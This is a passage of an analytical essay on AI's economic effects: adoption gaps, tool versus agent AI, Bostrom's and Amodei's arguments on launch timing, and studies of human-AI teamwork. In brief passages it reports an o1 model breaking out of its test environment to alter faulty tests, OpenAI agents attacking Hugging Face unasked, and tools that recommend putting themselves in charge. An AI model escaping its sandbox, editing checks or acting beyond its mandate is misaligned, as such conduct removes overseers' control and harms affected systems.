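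The split comes from comparing subgroups in a fairly small trial, and the gain for strong owners is less certain than the difference between the groups. Together with the other studies, though, it suggests what determines who benefits.

| Study | What the AI supplied | What people still had to do | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents, United States and abroad | A reply to send | Check it and send it | Novices |
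| Professional writing | A draft | Edit it | Weaker writers |
| Nigerian students | Practice and explanations | Learn from them, with a teacher's help | Everyone, stronger students more |
| Kenyan business owners | General advice | Choose which advice fitted the business | Stronger owners |
| Programmers online | Code | Decide what to build and fit it in | Experienced programmers |

Novices gained most when the AI produced nearly finished work and mistakes showed up quickly. When people had to choose the task or pick from several plausible suggestions, how much the AI helped depended on their own judgement. The studies used different models and measures, so this pattern is only suggestive. It also fits the hotel owner with her website in six languages. She gains a lot because most of the text is simple, but she can't tell which sentences are wrong.

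A more capable system might close the Kenyan gap by looking at a business owner's accounts and telling her which suggestion to follow. She would probably earn more, but she would make fewer of the decisions involved in running her business.

### Use by country

People who can't use the tools get none of this help. Microsoft (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It uses anonymised data from its own software, adjusted for device ownership and internet access. Microsoft continued the series in its report for the first quarter of 2026, and the Chinese news site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives the second-quarter figure as 18.8%.

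| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | North as a multiple of South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and in percentage points it is, but the ratio between the two groups has barely changed. Use grew by about 25% in both over the period. In the latest quarter it grew proportionally slightly faster in the South, though rounding could account for that. Poor countries aren't catching up, but they aren't clearly falling further behind in relative terms either.

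These figures also count users without measuring how much they use AI. *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, on the Polish site Forsal.pl, points out that one visit to any of 19 tools in the period counts as use. Someone who asked a single question therefore counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. Microsoft also has less data where fewer people use its products.

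Anthropic's figures for Claude show much larger differences, because they measure the amount of use. In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times, so the average working-age person in Singapore used it about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. By July 2026, Australia ranked first at more than six times its predicted use, according to *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026). The top twenty countries accounted for 48 percent of use per person in February 2026, up from 45 percent, while the gap between American states shrank.

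Income accounts for much of the difference. Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per person tends to use Claude about 0.7 percent more. Amodei puts GDP per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, which at that rate would mean roughly 13 times as much use in the United States. These figures cover only Claude, which is popular with programmers, and people in poor countries may prefer free or Chinese alternatives whose use Anthropic can't see. In countries where few people use Claude, those who do tend to use it for complex, technical work, so it probably reaches the best-educated people there first.

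Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Language is also a barrier. Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages that are scarce online, use less AI than their income and internet access would predict. Many African languages are nearly absent from the data that developers use for training, and IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026) describes a project to collect more data in them.

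Price is a barrier mainly to the better tools. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, about 0.3 percent of GDP per person in the United States and 12 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Free versions and ordinary phones make access easier, and the Kenyan owners needed only WhatsApp. But on average, access made no measurable difference to their profits.

### Could AI make poor countries rich?

Amodei suggests aiming for a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year. Half the growth would come from better economic decisions, and half from new technology, including medicine, that spreads by itself as mobile phones did. He points to East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century because planners got a few important decisions right, such as promoting exports. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might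 match or beat that.

Amodei calculates that 20 percent growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present GDP per person in 5 to 10 years. With a constant population, GDP per person would rise from $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, a little below China's figure of roughly $13,000. But the region's population grows by about 2.5 percent a year, which would reduce the ten-year figure to about $9,700. That would still be nearly five times the present income, a faster rise than East Asia ever achieved.

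He is less confident here than about inventing technology, because people and institutions constrain an economy more than they constrain a laboratory. Corruption and poverty, for example, reinforce each other. He doubts that an AI could plan an economy, and he doesn't think governments should hand over their economic policy even if it could. The East Asian planners he cites also had the power to carry out their decisions, and many governments today already receive good advice that they can't or won't follow. He is more hopeful about health, because a campaign can deliver a vaccine without reforming the state. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

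Amodei also mentions that automation may make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised. The Oxford economist writing in The Korea Times in October 2026 considers this the main problem. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* calls AI "a rare path to greater prosperity" and points to countries that went straight to mobile phones without building landlines. The economist argues that the comparison fails because AI is eliminating the low-wage, repetitive jobs through which Europe, the Americas and Asia escaped poverty. Robots are taking over production lines, and chatbots threaten call centres, which employ more than 17 million people worldwide. Africa needs 21 million new jobs every year just to keep up with its population growth, and sub-Saharan Africa is already 3.4 percent poorer than it was ten years ago.

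The threatened call centre jobs are the smaller part of the worry. Even if all 17 million disappeared, the loss would be less than the number of new jobs Africa needs each year, and many of them are outside Africa. The larger worry is that factories and offices that might have come to Africa may now stay in rich countries and use robots and software. The commentary doesn't estimate how many would stay, and such an estimate is hard to make because it would have to include factories that were never built. Mobile phones are also an imperfect precedent for either side, because they gave farmers information, such as prices in the next town, but could not replace their labour.

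Both arguments could be right about different people. A Ghanaian clinic might get excellent medical advice, and a Ghanaian school better English lessons, while the country loses its chance to export what cheap labour makes. Ghanaians would be healthier and better informed, but would have no obvious way to earn a living from the rest of the world.

### Who owns the gains

Equality among workers is separate from how much they receive in total. Suppose the support firm's clients paid $14 a case before the firm adopted the assistant and $13 afterwards.

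| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A novice's pay | $100 | $112 |
| An expert's pay | $160 | $128 |
| Cases resolved | 260 | 300 |
| Clients pay | $3,640 | $3,900 |
| All wages | $2,600 | $2,400 |
| Left for the firm and its AI supplier | $1,040 | $1,500 |
| Wages as a share of what clients pay | 71% | 62% |

The workers' pay is more equal than before, so a study of pay among support agents would find that inequality had fallen. But a smaller share of the money now goes to wages, while the firm and its supplier have an extra $460 a day. Clients also gain, because they pay less per case. All of this can happen without full automation, which might reduce the share going to wages much further.

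The $460 goes to whoever supplies what is scarce. If only one company sells a good enough assistant, it can raise the price until the support firm hardly benefits. If several compete, or a free model does the job, the price will fall towards the cost of running it, which is mostly chips and electricity. Chip makers and power companies then collect more as long as their products are in short supply. When supply catches up, most of the gain should pass to the support firm's clients as lower prices.

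Owners can lose as well. The Oxford commentary puts spending on the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion so far and predicts that the bubble will burst and hit people's retirement savings. Many workers own a little of this capital through those savings, but the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares that households own. A boom in AI profits would therefore mostly make rich people richer unless governments taxed and redistributed it.

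Amodei separates access from ownership in much the same way. He is fairly optimistic that people in rich countries will get the new treatments, because markets lower prices and voters will demand access. But he writes that inequality of wealth "seems harder".

Sharing the gains is probably harder between countries than within one. An American whose job disappears can at least vote for a government that can tax the company that gained. If a call centre in Nairobi closes because its clients have switched to an AI service from California, Kenyan workers lose their wages, most of the profits go to the United States, and the Kenyan government has little to tax.

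## Whether these benefits need a general, autonomous system, and need it soon

A Kenyan call centre would lose its clients to an AI service that could do its agents' whole job. Biologists around the world use AlphaFold, which does only part of their work. People might therefore get much of the promised progress from systems that fall short of AGI, either narrow ones that do only one kind of work or general ones that leave every action to people. Those who want AGI quickly have to show that neither kind would be enough, and that waiting for something safer would do more harm than it prevented.

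### What a narrow system leaves undone

OpenAI's 2019 announcement gave the usual reason for wanting generality, that hard problems cross disciplines. Replacing the gas boilers in an old city, for example, involves building physics, electricity prices, tenancy law and the capacity of local power lines. A heating engineer might recommend a heat pump that the street's cables can't supply, and a grid engineer might never learn that tenants can't insulate flats they don't own. A system that mastered all these subjects could look for a plan that met all these constraints.

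Bottlenecks are another reason for a general system, because speeding up one step of research leaves another as the slowest. Now that AlphaFold predicts protein structures, drug developers wait mostly for clinical trials, which AlphaFold can't run. A general system could move on to recruiting patients, then to regulatory paperwork, then to whatever came next. Benjamin Jones's model supports this argument. In it, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of what researchers do.

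But this argument shows only that AI must cover many tasks, which several systems could do together. Insilico used one program to choose its target protein and another to design the molecule. People had to connect the two. That takes time, and people may miss ideas that depend on seeing the whole problem at once.

Until recently, most of AI's best-known successes in science came from narrow systems, including AlphaFold, machine-learned weather forecasts and the controller that holds plasma in a fusion reactor. AlphaFold leaves people in charge by design, because it predicts a protein's shape and cannot choose a disease to study or order a chemical. But each of these systems had plenty of solved examples, past records or a simulator to learn from, and many questions in biology and economics have nothing comparable.

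General systems have begun to catch up with narrow ones. Claude succeeded in its enzyme search by following up an odd pattern that a program written to look for known patterns would probably have missed. But the find is unproven, so narrow systems have the better record in medicine for now.

### Proposals that stop short of AGI

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, described "tool AI" in 2012 in a critique of an institute that studied the dangers of superintelligence. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays routes, while the driver chooses one and drives. A tool AI could be as intelligent as any agent. If a doctor asked it for a treatment, it could calculate which molecule was most likely to work, explain why, and list the alternatives and probable side effects, but it could not order the molecule or give it to anyone.

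Nobody could check a plan with thousands of steps as easily as a driver checks a route. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, also replied that the tool would have to choose which of countless consequences to mention. It could choose well only if its makers had already taught it what people care about, which is a large part of the problem the proposal was meant to avoid.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a collection of AI services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). One service might translate, another design chips, and another develop new services as needed. Together they could do nearly everything expected of AGI, including research to improve AI. No single service would pursue goals beyond its task, budget and deadline. That limit would help people keep control but would do much less to protect their jobs, since the services could do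 most of the work.

Drexler did not claim that nobody would build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him on the worries about them: "their importance is assumed, not debated". The post argues that anyone able to build safe general systems could probably use the same methods to build unsafe agents. Drexler's scheme therefore needs something besides good design to prevent people from building them.

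Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed legal limits on AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sees the danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and would let developers build systems with only one or two of these. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but only drives. Under his proposal, a general system could advise a laboratory on any subject but could not run it alone for months. Governments would cap the computing power used to train and run models, and would make developers liable for systems that combine all three traits. By 2026 the line was already hard to draw, since Anthropic's agents had, by the company's account, run their enzyme search almost unaided.

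Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. One part would produce theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. It could estimate how likely a compound is to damage the liver, or suggest which experiment would best separate two theories. It could also estimate the harm that another AI's proposed action might do and block the action if the risk was too high. It would have no goals, so it could not pursue a research programme. The paper offers a design and a research plan, but no working system. Users could also undo the restriction with fairly simple software that repeatedly asks the system for the best next action and carries out the answer.

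*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that researchers disagree about what AGI means, so they can't tell whether they are getting closer to it, and that the promise of generality lets them put off deciding what a system is for. The paper doesn't propose a system of its own, but calls for more specific goals, more variety among them, and more people involved in choosing them. A team that set out to halve the time it takes to diagnose tuberculosis in clinics without a doctor would know whether it had succeeded. It might also choose ease of use over raw ability, which researchers pursuing AGI have little reason to do. But specific goals can miss useful surprises, such as the discovery that language models trained on general text could translate and write code.

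### Agents against tools

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money than tools, partly because a tool has to wait for a person to approve each step. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps, the AI needs one second for each, and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. An agent working alone finishes in 17 minutes, while the tool and its user need about four working weeks, so commercial pressure will favour the agent.

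Agents also have an advantage in learning because they can choose their own evidence. Suppose a compound starts to kill cells at one of 1,024 possible doses. A system that picks each test can start in the middle, rule out half the range and repeat, finding the dose in ten tests. A system that learns only from doses other people happened to try might need many hundreds. Gwern extends this to the AI's own computing, arguing that a system can learn by trial and error which calculations are worth making, and will then outperform one that puts the same effort into every question.

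These advantages matter least where progress is slowest. If every step is an experiment that takes a day, a ten-minute human check adds less than 1 percent to the time. A tool can also recommend the next dose to test and let a person decide whether to run the test, which keeps most of the benefit of having the system choose. Keeping people in charge would therefore slow a clinical trial only a little, but it would slow software development a great deal. AI research is largely software work, so companies that want AI to improve itself have the strongest reason to remove people from the process.

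Tools may also gradually become agents. *Tools want to become agents* observes that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend putting itself in charge, because it is the most capable resource its owner has. The owner could refuse, but would then have to accept a worse plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair faulty tests. If that tendency is general, a developer who wants a capable tool will have to work to keep it from becoming an agent.

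### Bostrom's argument for speed

Designing safer systems takes time, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to work out how long people should spend on this. He has long argued for great caution about anything that might end humanity, but here he considers only people alive today and looks for the launch date that would give them the most life. Since about 170,000 people die every day, he compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal heart condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

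In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it lengthens the average life whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If medicine added only 20 years, so that people could expect to live 60 more years, the limit would be 33 percent. These limits compare launching now with never launching, but most people who want to slow down would rather launch later.

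Bostrom therefore adds a second model, in which safety work lowers the risk every year while people go on dying. The best delay, t, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe if AGI is launched today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

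Suppose safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. The best choice is then to launch now if the risk today is 5 percent, to wait about eight months if it is 20 percent, and to wait about nine years if it is 50 percent. If safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, launching now is best even at 50 percent, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

Other assumptions change these figures. In the 20 percent case, discounting future years by 3 percent a year lengthens the wait to 2.6 years. If life after AGI would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch now. Allowing for people's reluctance to risk the years they already expect to live brings the wait back to about a year.

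Bostrom then distinguishes the time before AGI exists from any pause after developers have built it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. In his models, the best policy often includes a pause of a few months to a few years at that stage, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also thinks a badly designed pause could do harm by pushing development into secret or military programmes, or by becoming a permanent ban.

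Bostrom accepts that people could reasonably wait much longer for AGI if medicine developed without it reduced deaths from ageing. If they were confident that such deaths would fall by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay for safety work would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would now. Any medical success from narrow AI therefore weakens the case for hurrying towards AGI, though he doubts that such gains would come quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials.

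Bostrom's model overstates the harm of delay because it assumes too high a death rate. He uses 2.5 percent a year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life. Among 8.2 billion people, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, but only about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76 percent. The world's population is fairly young, so most of the deaths that produce his average are decades away, and the lower rate is a better guide to a delay of a few years. Using it in his formula raises the best delay in the 20 percent case from eight months to about eleven years, or nearer ten if the death rate rises as today's population ages.

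### What a year's delay costs

A 1% risk of extinction among 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Delaying AGI by a year would lead to at most about 62 million deaths, even if AGI would have prevented every death that year. A year's delay therefore saves lives in expectation if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

The table shows how that break-even changes with what people count. "Modest medicine" means each person saved gains 20 years and the average person can then expect 60. Future generations are the roughly 130 million people born each year over the next 1,000 years.

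| What is counted | Cost of a year's delay | Gain from removing one point of risk | Break-even (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, if AGI prevents every death | 62 million | 82 million | 0.76 |
| Lives, if AGI prevents half of deaths | 31 million | 82 million | 0.38 |
| Years of life, modest medicine | 1.2 billion | 4.9 billion | 0.25 |
| Years of life, 1,400 years each | 87 billion | 115 billion | 0.76 |
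| Lives, including future generations | 62 million | 1.4 billion | 0.045 |
| The same, if AGI would also end other extinction risks of 0.1 point a year | 200 million | 1.4 billion | 0.14 |

Very long lives do not strengthen the case for speed in this calculation, because someone killed in a catastrophe loses the same 1,400 years as someone who dies just before the cure. Counting future generations greatly weakens the case, because a delay would harm them little, while extinction would mean they never exist. For people who care about the distant future, the remaining reason to hurry, shown in the last row, is that AGI might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against such background risks and finds that humanity could rationally accept a launch risk of a few percent. Binder adds that selfish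 people who value their own survival should accept more, which is worrying if such people run the companies.

None of these figures measures how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. If the delay removed a tenth of a percentage point, the first row would mean 62 million deaths to avoid 8 million. If it let a careless developer take the lead, it could increase the risk. People who agree on the arithmetic can therefore still disagree about whether to wait, depending on how much they expect safety research to achieve.

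The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and reduces people's interests to the length and quality of their lives. Häggström thinks most people would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1 percent chance that AI would kill everyone. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

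Readers made similar points in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold that only existing people matter. He sees that position as one part of a more complicated view, and said that working out its implications doesn't settle who should decide. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

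Bostrom's critic is right about that difference. Giving future people even a tenth of the weight of living ones would lower the break-even in the table's first row to about 0.3 points, less than half the original figure. Bostrom makes a stronger point when he says that delay hurts some people more than others. A healthy 25-year-old can wait ten years for a cure that would come too late for a dying 80-year-old. He argues that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor would favour an earlier launch.

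### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) still expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet he now wants companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable, and thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

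In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also alarmed when, in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over much of the internet.

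Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

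On the assumptions in the table's first row, a two-year delay would lead to up to 124 million deaths, so it would have to remove about 1.5 percentage points of risk to be justified. If the risk were 10 percent and two years of work cut it by a quarter, the delay would remove 2.5 points, which is enough. If the risk were 1 percent, the delay could not be justified, because there would be less than 1.5 points to remove. Amodei's two positions are therefore consistent as long as he thinks the risk is substantial and that researchers know how to reduce it.

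Amodei (2026) went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that AI carries no fixed probability of disaster because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief without explaining it. The complaint is fair, because how long it is worth waiting depends on the size of the remaining risk.

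Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If this delayed every cure equally long, it would lead to at most 10 to 15 million deaths, at 170,000 deaths a day. To offset them, the wait would have to reduce risk by 0.12 to 0.19 of a percentage point. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

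Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the harm from such a ban would depend on what remained legal. If narrower systems could still find drugs and run trials faster, patients would lose only the cures that needed something more powerful.

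## When a person working with AI does better than AI alone

Under Tool AI, or under the legal limits that Aguirre proposes, a person would approve what a system suggests. There may be good reasons for that unrelated to accuracy, such as consent or responsibility. But the person improves the result only if they know something the AI doesn't and can tell when to overrule it. A translator who knows an author's private jokes meets the first condition. If she also rewrites good sentences as often as bad ones, she fails the second, and the client might do better with the machine's draft.

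*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a person and an AI as complementary only if they make fewer errors together than either makes alone. Most claims of amplification rely on an easier test, whether a person does better with AI than without it. The support agents who resolved more problems with an assistant passed that test, but an employer deciding whether to keep them would want to know whether they and the assistant together do better than the assistant alone.

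### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a person gets 80 percent of yes-or-no questions right and an AI gets 90 percent right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is just as likely to miss a question the person got right as one the person got wrong. The table shows the expected results for 100 questions.

| Who is right | Questions | Right if the AI always decides | Right if a coin settles disagreements | Right with perfect choice |
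|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Only the AI | 18 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Only the person | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 85 | 98 |

Perfect choice between the two answers would give 98 percent, well above what either achieves alone. Choosing at random gives 85 percent, which is worse than ignoring the person. The two disagree on 26 questions, and the AI is right on 18 of them, so the person adds something only by choosing rightly in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69 percent. In general, if the person is right with probability p and the AI with a higher probability a, the share they must exceed is

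a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

The person can't reach 69 percent by sticking to their own answers, which were wrong on 18 of those 26 questions. They need to judge, case by case, how far to trust themselves. Suppose they get every question right in one half and 60 percent right in the other, which still averages 80. If they overrule the AI only in the first half, they get all 50 of those questions right and the AI gets 45 of the other 50, for a total of 95. That is five more than the AI gets alone, even though the person is worse than the AI on average.

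It also helps if the person and the AI make different mistakes. If the person gets wrong every question that the AI gets wrong, choosing between their answers can't improve on the AI's alone. An AI that learned from the same textbooks as a doctor may share many of her mistakes. But people can also discuss a question with an AI, and when the question has many possible answers, the discussion may lead to one that neither first proposed.

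### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of individual scores. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64, so the average assisted person did better than about 74 percent of unassisted people. But the human-AI pairs did 0.23 worse than the better partner working alone.

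When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, the people got 55 percent right, the AI 73 and the pair 69. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

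The kind of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 when they had to decide between fixed options, and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or a picture. The creative gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically clear. Creative work often contains routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned different parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance.

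*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of those systems were much simpler than today's. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI, using almost entirely different experiments. Across the 420 papers they included, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This shortfall looks larger than the earlier one, but the margins of error overlap and the experiments differ, so the difference is poor evidence of a trend.

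AI agents did nearly all the searching and reading for the new analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from another company checked others. The researchers call this a sanity check, and errors may remain. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits for people, which often means that disappointing small studies went unpublished. The negative result for pairs looks more reliable, since removing the outliers shrank it to 0.20 but did not eliminate it.

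Pairs of a person and an AI did better in the experiments that divided the work between them. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, since those studies may have differed in other ways.

### Why people choose badly

Two research teams have measured how much accuracy would improve if someone always chose correctly between a person's answer and an AI's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 questions of the kind that people who supervise AI must answer, such as whether a chatbot is lying or an agent's plan is dangerous. The majority vote of three online workers was right on 62.5 percent of them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. On 12.7 percent only the workers were right, and on 15.5 percent only Claude was, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would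 have raised accuracy to 78.0 percent.

To match Claude, a method of choosing between its answer and a person's had to be right in only about 55 percent of the cases where exactly one of them was right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of test, model and confidence measure, with several rules for deciding whose answer to take. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Gains were possible, and the best achievable result was higher for people paired with an AI than for two AI models paired together. But the researchers had no signal that identified the AI's mistakes.

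Seeing the AI's suggestions made people less accurate on the questions it got wrong, where their help mattered most. In one version, workers saw Claude's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Their accuracy rose by 7 points on questions that Claude got right on its own, but fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on questions that Claude got wrong. When Claude's top answer was wrong but another of the three was correct, workers who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11 percent of the time in one test set and 16 percent in another. The researchers did not design this as a controlled comparison. They also deliberately picked questions that models often got wrong, so everyday work probably offers less room for people to help.

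In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied a pair with a larger gap in accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 percent of the questions correctly, and majority votes of ordinary people answered 49.9 percent correctly. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions. Combining their answers by confidence gained just 0.4 percentage points, because neither the people's confidence nor the model's distinguished right answers from wrong ones well enough.

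Some people working with AI do better than either would alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. When both a conventional ordering formula and a language model advised them, they did about 10 percent better than the stronger of two alternatives, a person using the formula without the model and the model using the formula without a person. This might be because an order is a quantity, so a person can adjust a recommendation without rejecting it. The result covers only three simulated situations.

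### Doctors who hold on to their first answer

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six unpublished written cases from real patients. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4, 74 percent for doctors without it, and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone.

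The trial is now mainly a historical benchmark, and its design favoured GPT-4. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave the model, and doctors had already summarised each case, so the trial did not test interviewing a patient or deciding what to look for. Later trials found larger benefits for doctors, but the ranking did not change.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
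|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4, general medicine | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, GPT-4 set up to collaborate | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5, kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much. *From Tool to Teammate* starts from the possibility that doctors might be bad at prompting. It tests two ways of working with a version of GPT-4 that was given instructions to support collaboration. The result suggests that better design can close much of the gap.

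*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), the kidney trial, shows where the rest of the gap comes from. Doctors in the AI group gave their own diagnoses first, then saw GPT-5's and could revise them. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctors corrected only 85 of those. In the 69 cases where the doctor was right at first, wrong advice from GPT-5 spoiled the answer only once. These doctors turned down a lot of good advice, whereas Shi's online workers accepted too much bad advice. Committing to an answer first may make people slower to give it up, which would help when the AI is wrong and hurt when it is right.

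Experience still mattered in a study of rare bone and joint diseases, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*. After doctors saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy rose from 42 to 69 percent among mid-career doctors and from 59 to 83 percent among senior doctors. Both groups saw the same suggestions, so the remaining 14-point gap must reflect what the senior doctors knew. Part of the improvement may have come from seeing the same 40 cases twice. In a rheumatology trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students using a language model did better than both students without one and the model alone, which is rare in medicine.

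The trial *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave 92 doctors five written cases about how to treat patients after a diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Choosing a treatment involves weighing several reasonable options, so a list of considerations the doctor might have missed is useful even if the doctor rejects half of them.

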